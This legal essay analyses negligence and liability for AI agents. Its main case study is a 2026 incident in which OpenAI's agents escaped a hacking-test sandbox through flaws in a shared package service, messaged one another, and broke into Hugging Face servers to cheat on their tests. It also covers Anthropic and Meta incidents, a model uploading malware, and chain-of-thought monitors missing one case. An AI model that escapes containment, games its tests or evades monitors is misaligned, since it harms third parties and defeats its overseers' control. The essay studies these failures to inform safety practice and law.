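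## Applying the test: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later published a technical report listing the warnings its staff had received and how they responded. The report makes the incident unusually useful for examining whether a company took reasonable care, even though the two main lawsuits over it rely on other laws.

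### What happened

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model meant only for internal research on ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, the sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access, but it let them fetch software packages from a shared internal service. The agents found flaws in that service and reached the internet through it. The experimental model did most of the damage.

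OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on their tests. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and copied four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part, according to research groups cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | OpenAI's response |
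|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and saw forbidden internet access | None described in its report |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Opened a security incident, took the service offline, then rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked |
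| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None, because nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because nobody noticed |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alarm | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found the link to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |

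### Was the harm foreseeable?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tests were impossible, the models had learned to keep trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their task. Probably nobody could have predicted that combination, but under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the events that led to it. The type of harm here was unauthorised access to other people's computers, which was an obvious danger if agents whose job was to break into computers ever reached the internet.

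OpenAI's better argument is that it had put the agents in a sandbox, and they got out through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. That sounds a little like Lord Reid's falling ceiling. However, ExploitGym tests whether a model can discover and exploit flaws, so a company running it has to allow for the possibility that the model will find one in the sandbox. The agents had also done this before, in late June, when they took control of the same package service through a different flaw that was also previously unknown. By 7 July OpenAI had good reason to expect that the agents might find another flaw, even though it could not have known which one.

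The argument was stronger earlier in the year. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, so in April a reasonable company might have thought the danger remote. A court should therefore judge each decision by what the company knew at the time.

### Which precautions were available?

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of its usual safeguards. Its public products include software that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and a hacking test cannot measure much with that software on. The company uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so the burden of keeping the software on would have included losing information needed for that decision.

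This reason does not apply to the other controls. For example, the tests would have been no less informative with separate passwords for each run, a stronger barrier between the agents and the package service, or a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought). OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of some of its internal coding agents, but had focused on them more than on research tests. A plaintiff could compare such a monitor to the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, and the argument would be somewhat stronger here because the defendant itself already used the device elsewhere.

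OpenAI could also have treated the hardest tasks separately, namely the 198 out of 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful for measuring the best models. Running them in a more isolated environment would have had less of a downside. However, OpenAI did this analysis only afterwards and may not have known in June how strongly impossible tasks encouraged cheating.

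The simplest precaution was to keep the tests switched off while engineers looked for other ways out of the sandbox. Suppose, using invented figures, that another week's delay would have cost $1 million and that a break-in at an outside company would cause $20 million of harm. The delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a break-in by at least five percentage points. Agents had gained forbidden internet access in May and taken over the package service in June, so a jury could reasonably think that the delay would have lowered the risk by more than that.

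### Notice and response

On 27 June the responders learned that agents were using the package service to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Their lack of knowledge may explain the mistake, but it is a weak legal defence, because what the responders knew would usually count as the company's knowledge. A company that runs dangerous tests also needs a way to get such information to the people who can stop the tests.

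Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack computers, so a security tool may raise many alarms when nothing has gone wrong. This makes the advice not to stop the run easier to understand. Dismissing the alarm for that reason without investigating would have been an ordinary error. But the responders did investigate, and they found agents using a shared service in a way nobody had intended. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later, which left plenty of time to act.

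The response on 5 July was much better. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared password from new runs, blocked the flaws it had found and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker, JFrog. It resumed the tests after two days, and within about a day of resuming, the agents were back on the internet.

This decision is the easiest to criticise. OpenAI had repaired only the routes it knew about, and its own models had just shown that they could find new ones. Like a list of prohibited actions, the repairs did not cover routes nobody had thought of. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly reply that engineers seldom wait for proof that no flaws remain, and that two days of repairs was a serious effort. A jury might accept this, but it would want to know whether anyone had considered running the tests without the package service.

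The alarm on 19 July came six days too late to protect Hugging Face. In the hours before responders began stopping the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem, and expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real one within another 30 minutes. It is also developing software that ends a test if nobody answers the alert.

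### OpenAI's tests after the incident

Some of OpenAI's later findings suggest that better controls would have helped. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product Codex uses, and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test to less than 1% of the baseline. Auto-review, the reviewer model in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

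OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the fact, and calls the last two preliminary. Its researchers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, which makes detection easier than it would have been in July. A warning also has to prompt the right response. On 27 June a security tool alerted people, who traced the problem to its source and let the run continue. A day's warning would have protected Hugging Face only if someone had responded differently.

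The 1% figure is relative to the baseline, so its practical meaning depends on the baseline rate. If agents had compromised outside systems in half of the baseline runs, a reduction to 1% of that rate would still leave one run in 200. Such a reduction would be well worth having, but one agent that finds a way out can do a lot of damage, and it may tell the others how.

### Later safety improvements as evidence

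A plaintiff might want to show the jury everything OpenAI changed afterwards. The company required research agents to run in virtual machines, removed the package service from that environment and greatly expanded its monitoring. The natural argument would be that OpenAI could have made these changes in June, since it was able to make them in July.

American courts generally do not allow that argument. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code contains a similar rule. These rules are mainly meant to keep companies from leaving a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. Such evidence can also be misleading, because a company that learns from an accident and adds safeguards may have been reasonably careful beforehand.

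The rule has limits that matter here:

- It covers only measures taken after the injury in question. OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 5 and 6 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could use those repairs to show what the company already knew.
- A plaintiff may use later measures for other purposes. If OpenAI told a jury that stronger isolation had been impossible, the plaintiff could answer that the company introduced it within weeks.
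- Someone injured in a later incident could cite the July improvements, because by then they would be earlier measures.
- In California the rule does not apply to strict liability for defective products, where the jury is not deciding whether the defendant was careless.

OpenAI's technical report is harder to classify. Many federal courts distinguish repairs from the investigation that led to them, and admit the investigation. A judge might therefore let a jury see the timeline but exclude the statement about the new monitor, which partly describes a later improvement. If judges admitted everything in such reports, companies would have a reason to publish less, and other developers would lose information that could help them prevent the next incident.

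### The lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and broke its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

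OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The reply helps OpenAI on the question of common practice because it suggests that other careful companies had the same difficulty. But it also makes the danger look more foreseeable, at least from when the labs recognised it.

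The two accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI reports that its own security tool issued an alert on 19 July, and that its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day and established the connection. OpenAI's monitoring looks better in the second account, but in both accounts OpenAI discovered the problem after the attack was over.

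Although much of the complaint reads like an accusation of carelessness, California has not pleaded negligence. Its claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition:

| Claim | What the plaintiff mainly has to show | How it differs from negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interferes with the rights of a considerable number of people | The state does not have to prove a particular victim's losses to have the danger stopped |
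| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Misleading statements about safety can be enough, even if the sandbox was reasonable |
| Negligence (not pleaded) | OpenAI owed the injured person care, fell short of it and so caused the loss | The plaintiff has to prove every element, including its own injury |

The nuisance claim is the closest to the Hand formula. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. A court that accepted this argument would have weighed many of the same facts as a jury in a negligence case. A court could rule on misleading statements without deciding how strong a sandbox had to be.

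California wants court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The orders would make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The case is undecided, and the allegations are unproven. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) also announced a subpoena in August, after a group of states had written to OpenAI demanding information.

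Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September to stop its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST is not aware of having been hacked itself, and that its founder decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

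LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute and on AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), accuses OpenAI of accessing Hugging Face's systems "knowingly". Even if OpenAI cannot blame its agents, LASST may have to prove that someone at the company had the necessary knowledge. A negligence claim would not require this proof, since a company can be negligent about a break-in it never knew about.

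Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, sees a similar problem in the UK's computer crime law, which dates from 1990. The firm thinks the law may not fit a case in which someone was merely careless in containing an agent.

Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff in a negligence case, but even if it changed its mind and sued, it might have trouble recovering its losses. Much of its loss was probably the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, and courts generally do not award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that interference with its servers or data counted as property damage, or that an exception applied. A court may therefore never rule on whether the sandbox was good enough, even though this is the best-documented sandbox failure.

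### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The tests took place in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

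Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access (Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). OpenAI had a separate incident of the same kind with Irregular, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*.

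| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached the internet | Through unknown flaws in a shared service | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through a connection left open by mistake |
| Warnings to staff before the harm | Forbidden internet access in May, an alarm in June and a security incident in July | None reported | None reported |
| How the company found out | An alarm, then contact with Hugging Face | A review of old records | Irregular told it |

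A plaintiff would have to argue these cases differently. OpenAI had the stronger barrier but also had repeated warnings. Anthropic reports no warnings, but a much simpler precaution would have prevented its incidents: checking before the tests whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have helped, along with watching the logs in real time and telling the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

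Anthropic and Meta could try to blame Irregular. A company is often not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though there are exceptions for especially dangerous work. The company must also take care in choosing and supervising the contractor. A developer that supplies a model able to break into computers has good reason to run its own tests of the contractor's sandbox. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible engineering but does not settle how a court would divide the fault.

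Anthropic's later investigation also gives a reason to be cautious about chain-of-thought monitoring. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief and had disregarded strong evidence against it. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the records, they caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

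OpenAI's monitor may be better, and the agents in its incident wrote openly about cheating. But a monitor that reads an agent's explanations can repeat the agent's mistakes, so a developer should not treat it as a substitute for cutting off the agent's internet access.

### What research tests show about ordinary use

In all of these incidents, people had told the agents to break into computers and had removed safeguards that the public versions have. The rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. For example, nobody could use Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, to estimate how often an office assistant will break into a stranger's computer.

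The same problem affects Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident. In a simulated hacking test that the model could not solve within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. The company also warns that it is hard to build tests that predict how a model will behave once people are using it.

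A test can still show that a failure is possible, so after July 2026 a company that relies on a single barrier to contain a capable agent cannot easily claim that nobody knew such barriers could fail. For a court, this is evidence that this type of harm is foreseeable, and it counts more against a developer running hacking tests than against the owner of 100 apartments. The owner's agent has no instructions to attack anything and runs with the developer's usual safeguards, so it would be unreasonable to expect the owner to defend the temperature controller against flaws unknown to its manufacturer.

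One early warning is more relevant to the owner because it came from office work. On 8 May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open without the internet. It worked on the problem for a long time, then tried and failed to break into the package service. OpenAI found that agents in training were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool they expected was missing or broken.

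This happened in a training run without the usual product safeguards, so it does not show how often a commercial agent would do the same. But the same situation occurs in apartment buildings. If a thermometer fails and the heating agent cannot finish its job, it may look for another way to do so. The owner can reduce that risk cheaply by letting the agent report that a task is impossible and having the controller alert the caretaker when a sensor stops working.

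## Proving causation and choosing a rule for omitted controls

If a jury finds that the owner of the apartments was careless to run the heating agent without a particular control, the tenants must still prove that the control would probably have prevented their loss. In a civil case, "probably" means a chance of more than 50%.

*New York Central R.R. v. Grimstad* (1920) shows how a plaintiff can fail to prove causation. A barge captain who could not swim fell overboard and drowned. His wife had run to fetch a line, but he had disappeared by the time she came back. The barge carried no life buoys, and a jury held the railroad that owned it liable. The Second Circuit reversed the verdict because the judges thought that only guesswork could show that a buoy would have saved him.

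### Would the control have worked?

It is usually clear whether a missing permission limit caused the harm. If the agent sets an apartment to 4 °C in a hard frost and the pipes burst, a working controller would have kept the room at 16 °C, so the tenants don't have to explain why the agent chose 4 °C. But if the pipes froze because the agent got a contractor to turn off the boiler, the controller would have made no difference, which can help the owner even if leaving it out was careless.

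When the missing control is a human approver, causation depends on what that person would have done. If the caretaker were no better than Anthropic's paid testers, an approval step would have failed about 86% of the time. The owner's best defence would then be that the step would not have prevented the harm, and the tenants would lose.

A court should not accept that defence easily, because reasonable care requires a gate that has some chance of working. The right comparison is with a clear request sent to someone who gets two a week, and the testers' results are a poor guide to how that person would respond. The owner might also quote Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR. He told a Senate hearing that in many cases agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’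 Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). That would excuse the owner from reviewing every temperature change, but not from reviewing the few boiler shut-offs.

A missing reviewer model is easier to assess than the caretaker, because an expert can replay the request to the model. If the version on sale at the time refuses the shut-off in 90 of 100 replays, the jury has a direct estimate of what the missing reviewer would have done. OpenAI made a similar check on its own records after the break-in at Hugging Face.

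A missing monitor is the hardest case, because several things have to go right after the alarm. Suppose it would have had a 90% chance of detecting the problem, the caretaker an 85% chance of taking the alarm seriously and a 65% chance of then arriving in time. The chance of saving the pipes is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.65 ≈ 0.497.

The tenants narrowly lose, even though each step would probably have succeeded. They would have a stronger case if they complained that the owner had no automatic switch back to an ordinary thermostat. That precaution doesn't depend on the caretaker, so the chance that it would have worked is close to 90%.

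Several omissions together can be easier to prove than one. If a gate and a monitor would each have stopped 40% of bad shut-offs, and they fail independently, the two together would have stopped

1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64,

or 64%. An owner who should have had both is liable. But if the developer should have supplied the monitor and the owner the gate, each can argue that its own control would probably have failed, and both may escape.

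The 50% rule can also leave a careless owner with no reason to improve. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a shut-off that causes $500,000 of damage. A gate that stops 40% of these prevents $2,000 of expected loss for $1,140, so leaving it out is unreasonable. Yet no tenant could prove that the gate would probably have prevented the shut-off. Some American courts solve a similar problem in medical cases by awarding damages for the lost chance. A patient who loses a 40% chance of survival through a doctor's carelessness gets 40% of the damages. Courts have mostly kept this rule to medical cases.

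### How courts relax the proof

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks many claims against developers will fail on causation. If a developer carelessly skips some safety testing and its model then gives someone dangerous advice, the injured person has to show that the tests would have found the fault and that the developer would have acted on it. That may be impossible because the system is so opaque.

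Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts have often relaxed the proof required when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a drug at twice the maximum dose, and the patient died of a rare lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In another case, a ship's captain did not search for a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The court made the shipowner pay in full, although a search might well have been hopeless.

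These decisions would help the tenants a good deal, because owners put approval gates on boiler shut-offs to prevent frozen pipes. They help less when the missing precaution is as general as "more testing", which might have revealed many different faults, or none. Weil's objection is therefore strong against vague complaints about how a developer prepared its model, but weak against claims about a missing limit. Judges relax the rule at their own discretion, so a plaintiff cannot count on their doing so.

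### When nobody kept a record

A missing log raises a different difficulty, because a log does not stop pipes from freezing. The tenants can never claim that its absence caused the damage, only that they cannot prove the cause without it.

The Supreme Court of California dealt with much the same problem in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son had drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that a statute required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The court observed that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, and it made the hotel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths. A court could likewise make an owner who kept no log prove that the missing control would not have helped. Unlike the hotel, however, a landlord has no statutory duty to log a heating agent's actions, so the tenants would first have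 to show that reasonable care required a log, which should not be hard when storage is so cheap.

To be useful in court, the log should record the agent's actions, which limits were in force, who had changed them, and what an approver saw, so that an expert can work out what a different setting would have done. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) recommends that the law require logs and clear signs that an agent, not a person, acted. Without such signs, a tenant who does not know that software runs the heating may never think to ask for its records.

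Developers can have a reason to avoid creating such evidence. Ramakrishnan compares a company that lets customers use a model only through its own servers, where it can log them, with one that publishes the model for anyone to download. Publishing the model makes misuse more likely and makes it harder for a victim to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury can at least count the riskier release against the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability provides no similar check, because a developer that nobody can connect to the harm pays nothing.

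### Who could have set the control

It makes sense to hold the owner and the developer each responsible for the controls they could have set, because the owner cannot rewrite the agent's software and the developer does not know where the building's pipes run.

| Control | Developer | Deployer (the owner) | User (the caretaker giving instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and permission limits | Supplies them, with safe default settings | Chooses passwords, network access and the temperature range | Usually cannot change them |
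| Approval gate | Builds it and makes requests readable | Decides which actions wait and who answers | Refuses requests that look dangerous |
| Monitor and stop mechanism | Supplies them and looks for faults across all customers | Sets the alarm threshold and finds someone to respond | Reports odd behaviour and stops the agent |
| Log | Makes the agent's actions recordable | Keeps the records | Little or nothing |

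Interface would divide responsibility according to the agent's autonomy, on a five-level scale. At levels 1 and 2, the user closely supervises narrow tasks and remains largely liable. Liability begins to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they bear most of it at level 5, where the agent decides for itself what to do. The proposal follows British law on self-driving vehicles, which shifts responsibility away from the person in the car once the car is driving itself. An insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

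The underlying principle that liability should follow control is a good one, but a single level for the whole agent can hide who controlled what. The heating agent might plan everything by itself and so reach level 5, yet its owner can still take two minutes to set a minimum of 16 °C for every room, while a car's passenger has no comparable setting. Interface also sorts everyone into developers and users, which leaves no clear place for a business that connects somebody else's agent to its own equipment. Applying the principle to each control separately is more accurate.

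### Contracts that shift the loss

Developers also try to divide responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the heating agent's developer uses such terms, the owner may have agreed to them with one click.

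The tenants have no agreement with the developer, so the terms cannot take away their claim against it. Suppose a jury awards them $500,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the developer, for shipping the agent with no temperature limits, and 40% on the owner. In states with joint and several liability, the tenants can collect the whole sum from either defendant. In others, each defendant pays only its share. If the contract also obliges the owner to reimburse the developer, the developer can then claim its $300,000 from the owner. If the owner is bankrupt, the developer will not get the money back, but the tenants keep their award.

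The tenants do have a contract with the owner, the lease. The owner could add a clause excusing its own negligence, but many states refuse to enforce such clauses in residential leases.

Contract terms that make an owner "solely responsible" often hold between businesses, and Interface notes that large suppliers can impose them on smaller customers who have no real choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that a discussion draft released by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The draft would also make developer and deployer jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm. Without such a law, an owner should treat "solely responsible" as a reason to install its own controller, since it may have to pay for the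 developer's omissions as well as its own.

### Financial and emotional harm

When burst pipes flood a building and the street outside, a tenant can sue for ruined furniture or for wages lost to a resulting illness. But the café next door usually cannot sue over a week's lost customers, because that loss is purely financial.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had carelessly approved a company's false accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost its money. Judge Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared that accountants might otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people. Physical damage is usually limited, but financial losses spread from one business to the next, so a small mistake could bankrupt a careful firm.

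An exception applies to people in a special relationship. Dickinson Wright cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered compensation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care in what it told him. A stranger who lost money because of the same chatbot would have found it much harder to win.

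Ramakrishnan accepts the general rule but thinks it produces absurd results for agents. A human who defrauds people is liable for deceit. If a careless developer releases a sales agent that does the same, neither is liable for deceit, because the agent is not a legal person and the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. Ordinary negligence law does not compensate the victims either. The same gap exists for serious emotional harm, as when a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child.

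Ramakrishnan would fill the gap with a narrow new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. A general duty to prevent emotional distress would go too far, because it might let users sue over the retirement of a chatbot they had grown fond of, as many had of OpenAI's GPT-4o. New York's highest court already took a step toward the narrow duty in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), when it let fraud victims sue an investment bank that should have known its employee might cheat people. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrong than the bank was, because the developer made the agent, while the bank only hired its employee.

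In one of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face, a model repeatedly gets into someone's database and damages nothing, but the victim has to spend heavily to find out what happened. Tort law now offers no remedy for this, so a court would have to borrow the prohibition from the federal anti-hacking statute. Doing so would remove Hugging Face's main obstacle to a negligence claim.

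The proposal would not cover honest mistakes. It would apply to an agent that steals $10,000, but not to one that pays $10,000 to the wrong supplier because two invoices look alike, since a clerk who did that would have committed no crime. Ramakrishnan tentatively suggests that courts might one day extend the duty to agents that make contracts by mistake. Ordinary errors will probably cause most of the financial losses from office agents, so businesses will still need contracts and insurance to deal with those errors.

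### Comparing the rules

Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have admitted that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop every unauthorised action. Suppose the owner has installed the controller, the gate, the monitor and a log, and maintains them well. On a freezing night, the agent makes a bad change, and just afterwards a part in the controller breaks without warning. The alarm reaches the caretaker too late, and $500,000 of the tenants' property is ruined. Whether this careful owner must pay for the damage depends on the legal rule.

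| Rule | What the tenants must prove | Result for the careful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, judged case by case | The owner was careless and this caused the damage | Wins, though perhaps only after a trial |
| Presumption of negligence | The agent clearly malfunctioned, or a usual control was missing | Wins if the records show reasonable care |
| Breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself | The owner broke a statute meant to prevent this type of accident, and this caused the damage | Wins after obeying the statute, unless it left out some other reasonable precaution |
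| Full safe harbour | The owner lacked one of the listed controls | Wins quickly |
| Strict liability for deployers | The agent caused the damage | Pays $500,000 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The product was defective and this caused the damage | Usually pays nothing, though the developer or the controller's maker may |

Ramakrishnan proposes a mild presumption of negligence against developers. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A malfunction might be conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, or a failure to meet a clear safety expectation, such as that a heating system will not freeze the pipes. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. This would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert willing to testify against the large AI companies,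 since many independent experts depend on those companies for access to models.

A court or legislature could extend the bolder version to deployers who leave out a widely used control. The deployer, unlike the tenants, knows why it left the control out. But the rule would hurt small owners who were careful but kept poor records, because they would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. A presumption of carelessness would still not settle whether the control would have worked. For missing approvers and monitors, the tenants would also need a presumption about causation, as in *Haft*.

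**Breach of a safety statute.** In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Judge Cardozo held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. A plaintiff who relies on such a breach must still show that it contributed to the accident. The rule is simple to apply if a statute names a specific control, but few statutes about AI do. California's frontier AI statute, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that private citizens cannot sue over breaches of these duties. A plaintiff might still cite a breach as evidence, but failing to publish a plan seldom causes an injury. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would be more useful because it would require developers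 of advanced AI to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), Omri Rachum-Twaig proposed a list of precautions for AI-based robots, including monitoring, built-in emergency brakes and continued software updates. Failing to take them would lead to liability, while taking them would return the case to ordinary tort law without guaranteeing immunity. This is wiser than a full safe harbour, which would protect anyone who took every listed precaution. An owner with a controller, a gate, a monitor and a log could meet every requirement on a list and still let the agent email the boiler contractor. If the pipes then froze, a full safe harbour would protect that owner, but under Rachum-Twaig's version the tenants could still argue that leaving the email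 open was careless.

**Strict liability.** American law imposes strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and on sellers of some defective products. A court is unlikely to consider heating an apartment block abnormally dangerous. Courts have not settled whether AI models are products, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

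European law is clearer. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but must prove a defect, meaning the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence or the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. Contracts cannot exclude this liability to the injured person. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, and it is aimed mainly at manufacturers. An owner who only switches the agent on would normally fall outside it, though one who substantially modifies the agent, perhaps by removing its built-in limits, might count as a manufacturer.

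### The case for negligence and the case for going further

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because it covers so many cases. Product liability requires a sale or other distribution, so it would not apply to a model that escapes from its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did, or to one that a thief steals from a badly secured server. A general duty of reasonable care applies to both. Strict liability might also discourage useful models. A tool that finds security flaws helps thousands of organisations that never pay its developer, but under strict liability the developer would pay for every attack carried out with it.

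Another of Ramakrishnan's arguments concerns harm too large for anyone to pay. Imagine a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes. Since it can never lose more than $5 billion, its expected costs look like this:

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost if a court would find the programme reasonable |
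|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | Not applicable, because a court would find it careless |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, the developer saves $10 million by choosing the advanced one, if it expects a court to accept that choice. Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme. But that programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and avoids at most $50 million of expected liability, so the developer has no financial reason to choose it in this example. The comprehensive programme is by far the best choice for everybody else, because it cuts the expected damage from $2 billion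 to $200 million. Neither rule is enough when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns, which supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion that governments must also regulate AI before it causes harm.

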